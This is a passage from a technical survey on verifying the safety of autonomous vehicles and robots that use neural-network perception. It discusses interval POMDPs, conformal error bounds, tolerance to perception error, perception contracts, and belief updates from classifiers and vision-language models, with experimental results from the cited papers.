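Cleaveland and colleagues tested the method on an emergency braking system. A car approaches a stationary obstacle and must stop at least 5 metres before it. The controller considers how long the car would take to hit the obstacle at its current speed, and how much distance the car has beyond what it needs to brake. It brakes lightly if one of these falls below a threshold and fully if both do. If the detector misses the obstacle, the car doesn't brake at all in that time step.

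The car starts 50 metres from the obstacle, travelling at 20 metres per second. To stop in time, it would need a steady deceleration of 4.4 m/s² if it braked at once, or 8 m/s² if it braked one second later. The artificial detector finds the obstacle in only 18 percent of images at 50 metres.

The second experiment used the image network YOLO11 in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. To measure the detector, the researchers drove towards the Prius 500 times at 6 metres per second from about 210 metres away, which gave 181,000 labelled images. They then ran the full braking system 500 times, and the car crashed in 330 runs. The 95 percent confidence interval is 0.62 to 0.70 for the probability of a crash, and therefore 0.30 to 0.38 for the probability of safety.

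They compared several ways to build the detector's model. The table shows when each one's computed range contained the measured probability of safety.

| Model of the detector | Artificial detector | YOLO11 in CARLA |
|---|---|---|
| Single estimate per bin | Not for moderate or large bins | Never |
| Clopper–Pearson intervals, not widened | Only for very small bins | Only for small bins |
| Confidence intervals of the logistic curve | Almost the same result as with the true rates | Not for small bins |
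| Clopper–Pearson intervals, widened by δ | For every bin width | For every bin width |

Even the single estimates give a range of safety probabilities, because the vehicle model leaves some movements unspecified. Using the logistic curve directly works almost perfectly for the artificial detector, whose true rates follow such a curve. It fails for YOLO11 with small bins, which suggests that YOLO11's rates have a different shape. This also weakens the case for the theorem's assumption, since δ also comes from a logistic curve.

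A useful range must be narrow as well as correct, because a range from 0 to 1 always contains the true value. Cleaveland and colleagues plot the widths of their ranges but don't give the numbers, and they describe the ranges for larger bins as quite conservative. In the artificial case, the range still contained the true value when they reduced δ by 30 percent, so that case didn't need the full widening.

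The CARLA result shows that single estimates can be wrong even with 181,000 images. It is weaker evidence that the method can certify a safe car, because the tested car crashed in two thirds of its runs. Showing that the ranges are narrow enough in practice would require a car that rarely crashes and a computed lower limit close to its true probability of safety. The intervals are also calculated as if the images were independent, although they come from 500 drives with about 360 images each.

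### When the belief becomes a range

An agent that keeps a belief also has to account for uncertain error rates. Scarbro and Mangal do this with an interval POMDP, in which each entry of the observation model O(o | s) is a range. Suppose the warehouse robot, whose miss rate is between 6.2 and 15.0 percent, arrives with a belief of 0.25 that the aisle is blocked. After a first "clear" label, Bayes' rule gives a belief between 0.025 and 0.059. If the robot may drive only when the risk is below 5 percent, it has to wait, although the belief of 0.04 computed from a single error rate would have allowed it to drive.

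The update after each further observation combines every belief in the set with every allowed error rate. The number of extreme cases grows exponentially, so the exact set soon becomes too complicated to compute while the robot is running. Scarbro and Mangal therefore use linear programming to compute a simpler set that encloses it, with a lower and an upper limit on the probability of each state. A shield then allows only actions that are safe enough under every belief in the enclosing set. The method lets the true error rates change within their ranges from step to step, which makes the enclosing set larger but means the robot doesn't have to reprocess its whole history.

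They need a confidence interval for every pair of state and observation, and they combine the intervals with the union bound. This is stricter than necessary, because the counts in one row come from the same images and must add up to a fixed total. In four simulated tasks, including taxiing, their shield and its variants improved safety more than existing shields did. The version with the guarantee couldn't handle the largest models, and the faster version, which samples possible beliefs, doesn't have the same guarantee.

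### Bounding the size of the error

Some perception networks output a number, such as a position, and are nearly always slightly wrong, so a limit on the size of their error is more useful than an error rate. Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) use conformal prediction to obtain such limits in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*. They extend the method in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, published in December 2025.

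Basic conformal prediction bounds a new error by ranking past errors. If every ordering of N past errors and the new one is equally likely, then with probability at least 1 − α the new error is no larger than the ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest past error, where the brackets mean rounding up. This requires no assumption about the shape of the error distribution.

A moving vehicle makes a new error at every step, and the errors within a run are related. If an engineer applied the argument separately to each of 90 steps and combined the results with the union bound, each step's bound could fail with probability at most 0.05/90, and a finite bound would need at least 1,799 runs. Waite and colleagues instead divide the vehicle's states into regions and record the largest error that each run makes in each region. If the allowed failure probability of 0.05 is split equally among seven regions, each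 region's bound may fail with probability at most 0.05/7. If 1,500 runs pass through a region, its bound is the tenth-largest of the recorded errors. By the union bound, all the errors in a new run stay within the bounds for their regions with probability at least 0.95.

Regional bounds help because the errors depend on where the vehicle is. A single bound for the whole state space would have to be large enough for the worst places, such as a corner where the sensor performs poorly, but regional bounds can be small elsewhere. A genetic algorithm chooses the boundaries, giving more weight to regions that the vehicle visits often and to early steps, because early errors spread through the rest of the calculation. It uses a separate set of runs so that choosing the regions doesn't invalidate the bounds. The December paper also lets regions have different failure probabilities, as long as they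 add up to α.

A reachability analysis then uses these bounds to compute, for each time step, a set of states that is certain to contain the vehicle if the errors stay within their bounds. The probability that at least one error exceeds its bound during a run is at most α, so if none of the sets touches an obstacle, the whole run is safe with probability at least 1 − α.

### A car on a hill and a car in a corridor

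The first test is Mountain Car, a standard simulation in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. A network estimates the car's position on a track 1.8 units long from a greyscale image, and the controller receives the exact speed. The researchers trained the network on images with varying contrast but blurred the images in the 4,000 test and calibration runs, which made the network's errors depend strongly on position. The table compares regional bounds with the best result from an existing conformal method whose bounds vary with time.

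| Bounds | Largest reachable set at any step | Computing time | Runs within the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 regions | 0.434 | 96 hours | 95.2% |
| 4 regions | 0.166 | 111 hours | 95.2% |
| 7 regions | 0.114 | 283 hours | 94.8% |
| By time step | 0.177 | 48 hours | 94.2% |

With seven regions, the largest reachable set is about a third smaller than with the time-based method, but the computation takes almost six times as long. When a reachable set crosses the boundary between two regions, the tool has to follow each part separately. The placement of the boundaries matters as well as their number. In the earlier paper, Waite and colleagues found that five regions of equal size gave a largest set of 0.520, compared with 0.230 for four. A single bound for the whole track gave 0.939, more than half of the track's length.

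The other test simulates a one-tenth-scale racing car taking a corner in a corridor. The car estimates its heading and position from 21 laser measurements and always steers fully left or fully right. The improvement is small. With nine regions, the reachable sets had a total area of 2.456 m², compared with 2.469 m² for the best time-based result. The car's guaranteed distance from the walls was 21.0 centimetres, about a centimetre more than with any of the time-based bounds. Most of the branching came from the steering, because the tool had to follow both directions whenever the estimate could have either sign.

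The December paper limits the number of branches by merging similar ones and enclosing them in a larger set. With at most 25 branches per step, the analysis took 49 hours but guaranteed only that the car stays at least 9 centimetres from the walls. With 100 branches, it took 109 hours and guaranteed the full 21 centimetres. Allowing more than 100 branches didn't increase that distance, because the car passes closest to the wall before most of the branching happens.

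### Comparing the guarantees

An interval MDP gives a lower bound on the probability of safety, such as 0.915 for the warehouse robot, which the test data support at a chosen confidence level. The conformal method starts from an acceptable failure probability, such as 5 percent, and checks whether the vehicle can meet it. If the reachable sets touch an obstacle, the method gives no probability of safety, even if the vehicle would nearly always avoid the obstacle.

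The methods also suit different kinds of perception. An interval MDP suits a detector that sometimes misses a pedestrian, because it treats each miss as a random event, so several misses in a row are less likely than one. If a bound allows the detector to miss once, a worst-case analysis has to allow it to miss every time, and the reachable sets will include a crash. The conformal method suits a position estimate that is always a few centimetres off, because it works directly with the vehicle's equations of motion and avoids dividing the estimates into classes.

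The conformal bounds require calibration runs with the controller that the vehicle will use, and Waite and colleagues leave other controllers to future work. In contrast, an engineer can reuse the ranges in an interval model while improving the controller because, as Scarbro and Mangal point out, a new controller changes how often the vehicle visits each state but not the probability of each label in that state. Neither kind of range covers new conditions, such as the dark images on which TaxiNet made far more errors.

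The racing car's certificate is the more usable of those reported, because it shows that the car clears the corner with room to spare. But it covers only five seconds of driving and allows failure in one run out of twenty. Lowering that rate to one in a million with seven equal regions would take at least seven million calibration runs.

An interval MDP can reach such figures with far less data. Suppose a car crashes only if its detector misses an obstacle five times in a row, and the detector made no mistakes in 48 test images. At 95 percent one-sided confidence, the miss rate is at most about 6 percent, and raising that to the fifth power gives a crash probability below one in a million. But 48 images are not enough evidence to trust the car, because the calculation is correct only if a miss in one image doesn't make a miss in the next more likely, and two images taken a tenth of a second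 apart are nearly identical.

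## Working back from the requirement to the error the system can tolerate

Suppose an obstacle blocks an aisle 25 percent of the time, the robot takes one look, and every miss causes a crash. If the owner accepts a crash on 1 percent of trips, the miss rate m must satisfy 0.25 × m ≤ 0.01, so it can be at most 4 percent. In an aisle blocked 5 percent of the time, the limit would be 20 percent. These limits can be calculated without running the network, and they show how much testing it needs. For the first aisle, 74 pictures of an obstacle without a miss would establish, with 95 percent one-sided confidence, that the miss rate is below 4 percent.

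Several research groups start from the requirement, asking how large perception errors can be before the system fails, and only then examine the network.

### How far the table may be wrong

In April 2026, Kraske and colleagues posed a general version of this question, which they call the Policy Observation Robustness Problem. The engineer supplies a fixed policy, an assumed observation model O, and Δ, the largest acceptable loss of value. Value means expected total reward, which equals the probability of safety if a safe journey earns 1 and any other journey earns 0. The task is to find the largest δ such that

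V(O) − V(O') ≤ Δ for every model O' within δ of O.

"Within δ" means all entries of the table may change at once, each by up to δ, as long as each row still adds up to 1.

The warehouse robot gets through safely with probability 0.926 and the requirement is 0.9, so the margin Δ is 0.026. If only the miss rate changes, it can rise by just under 5 percentage points. If the false-alarm rate can rise too, the tolerance is smaller, because each unnecessary wait gives a new obstacle time to arrive. The worst-case probability is then 0.902 at δ = 0.04, which meets the requirement, and 0.896 at δ = 0.05, which does not. The largest tolerable δ is about 0.0435.

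If the robot instead drives only after two "clear" labels in a row, with a wait between them, its probability of safe passage rises to 0.978 and its tolerance rises to about 0.17, almost four times its earlier value. The extra look makes the robot much less dependent on an accurate table but lengthens its journey. Kraske and colleagues similarly compare two policies for a factory that inspects parts. One relies on a machine with 99 percent accuracy, and the other allows for a machine with only 90.2 percent accuracy. Both accept about 1 in 100 faulty parts, but the second can tolerate much larger measurement errors.

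The definition is a problem for classifiers because it requires an entry of zero to stay zero, whatever the value of δ. A tolerance computed from TaxiNet's confusion matrix would therefore treat any error that never appeared in the test images as impossible.

### Deviations that stay fixed and deviations that change

Kraske and colleagues solve two variants of the problem. In the "sticky" variant, the true observation model differs from the assumed one but stays the same throughout, as with a badly calibrated camera. In the "non-sticky" variant, the deviation can depend on everything the agent has done and observed so far. The non-sticky variant also allows every fixed deviation, so its tolerance is never larger than the sticky variant's.

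The difference between a fixed and a changing deviation matters for a rover deciding whether to cross a sandy corridor. The sand is passable if its grains are large and smooth, or small and angular. The rover measures the size first and then the texture. Suppose the grains are large and angular, so the rover should stay out. If it measures the size correctly, the harmful mistake is to read the texture as "smooth". If it mistakes the grains for small, the harmful reading is "angular". A fixed bias towards "smooth" therefore does harm if the rover measured the size correctly and helps if it didn't, whereas a changing deviation can do harm in both cases. For a 10 percent loss of value, the tolerance is 0.1078 if the deviation is fixed (sticky) and 0.1006 if it can change (non-sticky).

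Robust Interval Search solves both variants. A larger δ allows every model that a smaller one does, so the worst case never improves as δ grows. The algorithm can therefore repeatedly halve the range of δ by computing the worst case at the midpoint and keeping the half that contains the limit.

Computing the worst case is harder. The policies have a finite memory, and each observation moves the policy from one memory state to another. For the non-sticky variant, Kraske and colleagues prove that the worst deviation need only depend on the current memory state, not the whole history. This turns the problem into a Markov chain with ranges for its probabilities, which takes polynomial time to solve. They split each time step into a movement and an observation, because otherwise the solver could choose probabilities that no valid observation model produces.

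In the sticky variant, an unknown probability appears in many places in the chain and must have the same value in all of them. The method used, which is part of Storm, first ignores this condition, which gives a pessimistic answer, and then divides the range of possible values into smaller pieces until the answer is precise enough. In the worst case, the running time grows exponentially with the number of unknown probabilities.

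If the worst-case values are exact, both algorithms return a δ that meets the requirement and is as close as the user asks to the largest δ that does. The published programs approximate these values. The δ they return still meets the value threshold to within the chosen precision, but Kraske and colleagues say that convergence to the largest δ needs further analysis.

### Measured tolerances

The table shows the non-sticky tolerance for three standard test problems. In Tiger, a tiger is behind one of two doors, and an agent listens before choosing which to open. In RockSample, a rover uses noisy readings to decide which rocks to collect. In Baby, a carer decides whether to feed a baby that may cry without being hungry.

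| Problem | 5% loss of value | 25% loss | 85% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 0.0031 | 0.0149 | 0.0469 |
| RockSample, 5 × 5 grid | 0.1413 | 0.7063 | 1 |
| Baby | 0.0268 | 0.1405 | 0.4980 |

A tolerance of 1 means that no change to the observations can cause the stated loss. In RockSample, even the worst readings reduced the rover's value by only 35 percent. Kraske and colleagues also tried at least 100,000 randomly chosen extreme models for each problem, and the worst of these caused all or nearly all of the permitted loss, so the tolerances are not overcautious in these problems.

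Tiger's tolerance is so small that testing might not be able to confirm that the sensor's error is within it. In the usual version, the agent hears the tiger behind the correct door 85 percent of the time. Measuring that rate to within 0.0031 would take about 51,000 trials at 95 percent confidence. A policy with such a small tolerance needs redesigning before anyone pays to measure its sensor.

The non-sticky algorithm handled a RockSample problem with 16,385 states in 31 minutes. On a smaller problem of 6,273 states, it took about 6 minutes, while the sticky algorithm took about 3.5 hours. The sticky algorithm also ran out of memory on a version of Tiger with only 14 states, which the non-sticky algorithm solved in 0.013 seconds. The non-sticky tolerance is also safe to use for a fixed deviation, so the non-sticky algorithm is usually the better choice.

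### Robust POMDPs

Earlier research on robust POMDPs works in the opposite direction. The engineer specifies the set of possible models in advance, and the planner looks for the policy with the best worst case:

maximise over policies the minimum of V(O') over all O' in the set.

The interval POMDP of Scarbro and Mangal belongs to this family, and its set comes from confidence intervals. Kraske and colleagues call their task the inverse problem because they start with a policy and solve for the size of the set. Their approach suits a designer who has a policy but no reliable ranges, for example because a sensor will degrade in ways that nobody has measured. A designer can also combine the two approaches, first using a robust planner to produce a policy from the ranges the test data support, then using the inverse calculation to find how far outside those ranges the policy remains acceptable.

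### Leaving the network out of the analysis

All these calculations start from an assumed table, but the method that Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) present in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* doesn't need one. They remove the camera and network from the taxiing system, allow the estimates to take any value at any time, and compute which sequences of estimates keep the plane safe. The result is called the weakest assumption. A network keeps the modelled plane safe if and only if it satisfies this assumption.

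The analysis first checks that the plane is safe when every estimate is correct, so any remaining failure must come from perception. An algorithm then finds every sequence of events that ends in an accident and traces each one back to the last point where a different estimate could have prevented it. The assumption rules out the estimates made at those points.

In the simplest model, position is left, centre or right, and heading is left, straight or right, so there are nine possible estimates. The table shows how many of them are safe in each of three true states. The percentages are calculated from the error rates in the paper's appendix by multiplying those for position and heading, as the paper's model does.

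| True state | Safe estimates | Network's estimate is safe | Network's estimate is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, straight | 9 of 9 | 100% | 65% |
| Right side, straight | 6 of 9 | 88% | 41% |
| Right side, pointing right | 3 of 9 | 74% | 31% |

Most of the network's errors are harmless for the next move. When the plane is on the right side of the taxiway and pointing right, it must turn left, and three different estimates make the controller do so. Accuracy alone would be a poor measure of this network. Păsăreanu and colleagues propose using these lists of safe estimates to test and train networks, and Boeing uses them to help write requirements.

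The assumption can also act as a monitor that stops the plane when the next estimate would lead to an accident. The true state isn't available during operation, so the researchers compute a version that refers only to the estimates. This version has 7 states, compared with 99 for the model of the controller and plane. When there are 303 possible estimates, it has 301 states and takes 82 seconds to compute. Using PRISM, they confirmed that the modelled plane with the monitor never leaves the taxiway or turns too far.

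That guarantee depends on a very simple model of motion. The modelled plane starts at a known position and responds to each command in only one way, so the monitor can work out the plane's position from the commands alone. The monitor's seven states are the combinations of position and heading that the plane can reach. On a real taxiway, a gust of wind or a slipping wheel would make the monitor lose track of where the plane is.

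The monitor also has a practical drawback, because it prevents accidents by stopping the plane. With the appendix's error rates, it would stop the plane by the second picture about 8 percent of the time. Păsăreanu and colleagues find that the probability of a stop approaches 1 as the journey gets longer for both networks they tested. It does so much more slowly for the more accurate network, so a safe system of this kind still needs a good network to reach the runway.

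### Perception contracts

For a perception system that outputs numbers, the tolerable error is a region around the true value. Nautilus, a science magazine, compares this to a speedometer that is never wrong by more than 5 miles per hour: a driver who stays 5 below the limit on the dial will not speed. Nautilus uses the comparison to explain perception contracts, which specify a set of acceptable estimates M(x) for each true state x. A contract must meet two conditions:

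- Correctness: every estimate in M(x) leads to an action that keeps the system inside its invariant, a set of safe states that it should never leave.
- Conformance: the real network's estimate always lies in M(x).

Formal tools can prove correctness because it concerns only the controller and the motion of the vehicle. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) explains that nobody can prove conformance, since there is no formal description of which images belong to which state, so engineers can only test it. Such a test is still stricter than watching whether the vehicle stays safe. A car may stay safe on a dry road despite an error that would be dangerous at another speed or on a wet road, but the contract counts that error as a violation.

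In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) aim for such a replacement for the network to be safe, intelligible to people, and close to the real network's behaviour. The 2022 version of the work, *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* by Hsieh, Li and colleagues, divides the vehicle's states into cells. In each cell, linear regression on test images gives the centre of the set, which captures the network's typical bias. An optimisation program then makes the set as large as possible without including an estimate that would lead the controller to break the invariant.

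The error a system can tolerate depends on the invariant. Suppose a car is d metres to the right of the lane centre, and each step moves it left by half of the estimated distance. If the invariant requires that the car never gets further from the centre, a car at d = 1 can tolerate any estimate from 0 to 4. At d = 0.1 the range shrinks to between 0 and 0.4, and at the centre only a perfect estimate is allowed. If the car only has to stay within 1.2 metres of the centre, a centred car can tolerate any estimate from −2.4 to 2.4.

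Hsieh and colleagues found this effect in a simulated electric car that uses LaneNet, a network that detects lane markings. They measured the share of LaneNet's estimates that fell inside the safe set, which they call precision. With the smallest cells, precision was over 90 percent in several cells but close to zero around the lane centre, where the car is safest. Those low values disappeared when they required only that the car's error stay within a fixed limit, instead of requiring that the car not drift further out. Low precision can therefore result from an unnecessarily strict invariant rather than a bad network. Precision stayed low in the corners of the state space, where the car is in danger because it is far from the centre and pointing further away.

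At least 300 images per cell give 90 percent confidence that the true precision is no more than 0.062 below the measured precision. Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading precision as the probability that the whole system is safe, because they sampled states and conditions evenly, while a real car encounters some more often than others.

A newer method adjusts the conditions as well as the set. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) studies an aircraft that uses a camera to follow a landing path from 2.3 kilometres away. The paper's contracts guarantee stability, meaning here that the aircraft settles to within 3.6 metres of the path. The algorithm builds a set that contains a chosen share of the network's estimates and checks whether the aircraft would be stable for every estimate in the set. If not, it narrows the range of lighting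 or snow and tries again. The output includes the conditions in which the contract holds, so an operator knows when not to use the system.

The stability proof requires every estimate to lie inside the set, but the algorithm ensures only that a chosen share of them do. Even that share is less certain than stated, because the algorithm fits the set and measures conformance on the same images, while the inequality behind its confidence level requires the set to be fixed before the images are drawn. Measuring conformance on a separate test set would solve this second problem.

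### When the network breaks the contract

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, show what happens when conformance fails. They reverse the contract so that, while driving, the car can use it to list the states that could have produced a given estimate. The controller then acts as if the most dangerous of these were the true state. They prove that the car stays safe if the list always contains the true state. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2024), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, build similar lists that contain the true value with high probability.

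Miao and colleagues learned their lists from 5,000 pairs of true states and estimates, and tested them in the CARLA simulator on a car that has to stay in its lane behind another vehicle. They tested every combination of three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers, 54 scenarios in all. The car was safe in all of them with perfect perception, but with real networks it was safe only in the 9 with clear skies. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe, and in the corrected scenarios the car took on average 2.8 percent longer than with perfect perception.

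In all 12 remaining failures, the list had at some point left out the true state. This supports the theorem, because no failure occurred while its condition held. But the theorem doesn't give the probability of a crash once the condition fails, and the results suggest that this probability depends heavily on the controller. One controller was safe in all 15 bad-weather scenarios after the correction, another in 12, and the third in only 6. Either some controllers are more likely to stay safe when the list is wrong, or they keep the car in states where the list is more often right.

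On test data, the lists contained the true state 91.2 percent of the time. A drive involves many images, and if violations were independent, the contract would hold for ten images in a row only 40 percent of the time. Păsăreanu and colleagues make a related criticism of Hsieh's approach, arguing that measuring how close a network is to its abstraction doesn't give a strong guarantee for the system.

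A contract can give a probability of safety if engineers measure conformance over whole runs, as Waite and colleagues do with their conformal bounds. But that probability can be far too low when isolated errors are harmless. The two-look robot can miss an obstacle once without crashing, but a contract that forbids every miss would count that journey as a violation. The tolerance that Kraske and colleagues compute avoids this problem by treating errors as random events. The engineer must then show that the network's error rates stay within δ of the assumed ones.

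## Deciding directly on neural outputs, from class probabilities to vision-language models

Most of the methods described so far use a classifier's label and discard its class probabilities. Suppose the warehouse robot's belief that the aisle is blocked is 0.25, and its developers trained the network on equal numbers of blocked and clear aisles. Outputs of 0.51 and 0.99 for "obstacle" both produce the label "obstacle", so the robot uses its table of error rates to raise the belief to 0.6 in either case. If the outputs are calibrated, the belief should be 0.26 after the first and 0.97 after the second. A confidence threshold, like the one in DeepDECS, recovers part of this difference. Other researchers use the network's probabilities directly in the decision.

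### Removing the base rate of the training data

A classifier estimates P(state | image), but a belief update needs P(image | state). Write f(s | image) for the network's output and π(s) for the share of training images that show state s. If the network is calibrated on data like its training set, Bayes' rule gives

P(image | s) = f(s | image) × P(image) / π(s).

P(image) is the same for every state, so it disappears when the agent makes its beliefs add up to one. The update becomes

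b'(s') ∝ [f(s' | image) / π(s')] × Σ P(s' | s, a) b(s).

The only change from the standard formula is that f/π replaces O.

Suppose obstacles appear in half of the training images but in only 5 percent of the aisles where the robot works. An output of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 in the training data, where the prior odds are even. In the real aisles, the prior odds are 1 to 19, so the correct odds are 9 to 19, a probability of about 0.32. A robot that used 0.9 as the probability of an obstacle would stop far too often.

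The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If only 5 percent of the training images show obstacles, an output of 0.9 already reflects their rarity, and 0.9 is the right belief after a first look. A robot that multiplies the output by its own belief of 0.05 without dividing by π counts the rarity twice and gets 0.32, and it repeats the mistake at every later look.

The correction assumes that a blocked aisle looks the same in the training images as in the warehouse, and that only the frequency of blocked aisles differs.

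### Perception-Based Beliefs

In *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations*, Schäfers, Krale and colleagues (2026) build a planner on this kind of update. In their example, a car at a junction has a camera for the traffic light and a microphone for ambulance sirens. They assume that the image depends on only one part of the state, here the colour of the light. For each possible state, the car multiplies the classifier's probability for that state's light colour, the probability of the sound, and the belief predicted from the last action.

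The formula contains no π because Schäfers and colleagues assume that all colours are equally common. They prove that if the classifier's probabilities are exact, the update gives the same belief as Bayes' rule. Because the proof relies on equal frequencies, the probabilities must be exact for a balanced collection of images. With an unbalanced collection, even a perfectly calibrated classifier would lead to wrong beliefs unless the engineer rebalanced the images or divided each colour's probability by its share of the images.

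A planner also has to simulate future observations, but it cannot list every possible image. The method instead samples from a stored set of labelled images and runs the classifier on them, so the plan accounts for the classifier's mistakes. Separate images are used to train the classifier and to test the finished policy.

Two optional adjustments use an uncertainty score u, for example one minus the highest class probability, to reduce the influence of doubtful outputs. The threshold version ignores the image whenever u exceeds a limit. The weighted version mixes the output with equal probabilities for all classes, which get weight u, and ignores the image once u reaches 0.5. For a robot with a belief of 0.25, a classifier output of 0.9 and u = 0.4, the unadjusted update raises the belief to 0.75. With a limit of 0.1, the threshold version leaves the belief at 0.25. The weighted version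 lowers the output to 0.74, which raises the belief to 0.49.

### The comparison with end-to-end learning

The tests used three kinds of simulated task. At the junction, the car loses points for waiting and many more for crossing on red or in front of an ambulance. In the flower grid, a robot works out where it is from a photograph of the flower in its cell, and must pick one flower while avoiding poisonous ones. In the frozen lake, it must cross a slippery grid without falling into a hole. The table gives average scores on clean images; higher scores are better.

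| Method | Junction | Flower grid | Lake, 4 × 4 | Lake, 8 × 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner told exactly what the image shows | −3.32 | 57.8 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Perception-based beliefs | −3.57 | 56.6 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| The same, with threshold | −4.47 | 52.3 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| The same, with weighting | −4.11 | 56.5 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Classifier's output used as the belief | −3.41 | 45.1 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
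| End-to-end learning (DQN) | −6.35 | 34.5 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| Planner that ignores the image | −15.4 | 24.3 | 0.45 | 0.23 |

DQN is a reinforcement learning method that trains one network by trial and error to choose actions from images. It matched the planner on the small lake and did worse everywhere else. Some of that gap comes from the set-up. The planner received the exact rules of motion, while DQN learned everything from at most 300,000 interactions. DQN also used 64 × 64 pixel images, and the planner's classifiers used larger images and started from networks pretrained on a large public image collection. Comparing the planner with the fifth row, where it uses only the current output, gives a fairer measure of what the belief adds. Using earlier outputs made little difference at the junction or on the lake, but it raised the flower-grid score from 45.1 to 56.6, because the classifier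 made more mistakes there.

Schäfers and colleagues then corrupted a growing share of the images. The milder noise turned 20 to 40 percent of an image's pixels black or white, which cut the classifiers' accuracy from over 80 percent to about 40 percent. The harsher noise replaced the whole image. The belief-based planners lost performance more slowly than the other methods, and until nearly every image was corrupt, they beat the planner that ignores images. DQN kept up only under the milder noise, at the junction and on the small lake.

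The belief-based planners were weakest at the junction because their classifier was often confident and wrong on noisy images, and an uncertainty score can't detect errors that the network makes confidently. Calibration on clean images had not revealed this problem. The classifier's best temperature on those images was 0.961, so its probabilities needed almost no correction.

In the flower grid with noise, the version without adjustment did best. Schäfers and colleagues suggest that the classifier was uncertain between a few of the 25 flowers but still ruled out the rest. The threshold discards that information. An engineer could keep it by measuring how often each state produces an uncertain output, as DeepDECS does with failed checks.

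### Asking a vision-language model about the scene

Training a classifier takes labelled images for every new task. A vision-language model, which generates text from an image and a text prompt, can answer questions about a scene without such training. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (Azran, Navat and Keren, 2026) uses one as the source of a household robot's beliefs. Its system, RoVLaP, describes the world as a list of statements that are each true or false, such as "the cabinet is open".

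For each fact, RoVLaP asks a question like "Is the cabinet currently open?" and reads the probabilities that the model gives to the possible answers "yes", "no" and "unknown". If "unknown" is the most likely answer, the fact gets p = 0.5. Otherwise p is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The belief b in the fact then changes according to

ln(b' / (1 − b')) = ln(b / (1 − b)) + ln(p / (1 − p)).

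An answer of 0.5 adds zero, so it leaves the belief alone.

This is the perception-based update for two equally common states, and it has the same weakness. Nobody knows how often cabinets were open in the model's training data. Suppose the model answers 0.3 for a cabinet it can't see properly, only because most cabinets are closed. Five such answers in a row would push the belief from 0.5 down to 0.014, though the robot had learned nothing. The "unknown" answer prevents this if the model chooses it whenever it can't see the cabinet properly. An engineer could also use labelled images from the task to calibrate the answers for each fact, then divide the calibrated answers by how often the fact is true in those images.

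RoVLaP takes the most likely combinations of facts until their total probability reaches a chosen level, then looks for one plan that works from all of them. Suppose the top shelf is clear with probability 0.6, the bottom shelf is clear with probability 0.95, and the fridge is open with probability 0.9. If the facts are independent, the most likely of the eight combinations, with all three true, has probability 0.513. Adding the one that differs only in having a blocked top shelf brings the total to 0.855, and adding the one that differs only in having a closed fridge brings it to 0.912. For a level of 0.9, the robot therefore needs a plan that works from these three combinations.

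The true combination is certain to be in the set if the errors in all the beliefs add up to less than the chosen level. With 20 facts and a level of 0.9, the average error must be below 0.045. A second result is that repeated observations will eventually bring the beliefs this close, as long as the model is "weakly calibrated". Azran and colleagues describe this as being persistently better than a random guess, but their formal definition is much stricter and requires the model's best guess to be correct for every fact in every image. The model breaks this condition in one of the paper's own examples, where a radio sits behind the robot's gripper and the model's best guess is that the robot is holding a book.

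The experiments ran in a household simulator with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the vision-language model. In one baseline, the model wrote the plan itself. In another, an ordinary planner used the model's best guess for each fact. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

| Tasks | Model writes the plan | Best guess for each fact | RoVLaP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 20.0% | 40.0% | 86.7% |
| Medium | 7.1% | 21.4% | 57.1% |
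| Hard | 33.3% | 0.0% | 66.7% |

The gain comes from cases like one in which a bowl was hidden in a cabinet. The model that wrote its own plan tried to grasp the bowl directly. RoVLaP assigned some probability to the bowl being inside the cabinet, so it opened the cabinet first, which works whether or not the bowl is inside.

These large differences seem to come from small samples. The percentages fit 15 simple, 14 medium and 9 hard trials, which would mean 27 successes in 38 for RoVLaP, 9 for the best-guess planner and 7 for the model's own plans. Azran and colleagues also left out the kinds of task on which their planning software never finished, so a robot using RoVLaP could get stuck on those. On medium and hard tasks, RoVLaP's first plan was valid no more often than the best-guess planner's. Its advantage there came from revising its beliefs gradually and replanning much less often after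 the first plan.

### How well calibrated the answers are

In *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pretrained Perception*, a follow-up from November 2026, Azran and Keren measure how far such beliefs can be trusted. They build the same kind of set and also remove impossible combinations, such as an object in two places. Before doing so, they correct the model's probabilities with Platt scaling, which uses separate data to fit a curve from stated probabilities to observed frequencies.

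They tested GPT-4.1 and five models with published weights on images of stacked blocks, groceries on tables, and household scenes with hidden objects. In each cell below, the first figure is how often the single best guess was entirely right, and the second is how often a set with a stated probability of at least 90 percent contained the true state.

| Model | Blocks | Groceries | Household |
|---|---|---|---|
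| GPT-4.1 | 79%, 93% | 29%, 81% | 52%, 84% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 27%, 65% | 11%, 65% | 35%, 84% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28%, 81% | 10%, 69% | 37%, 88% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31%, 89% | 23%, 81% | 61%, 89% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 30%, 95% | 11%, 81% | 35%, 89% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 30%, 44% | 12%, 86% | 18%, 80% |

The sets are far more reliable than the best guess, which was usually wrong about at least one fact. But they reach their stated 90 percent in only 2 of the 18 cases, even after recalibration on images from the same task. They can also be large. GPT-4.1's sets typically contained one or two combinations for the blocks, while Qwen3-VL-8B's contained about 1,800 for the groceries.

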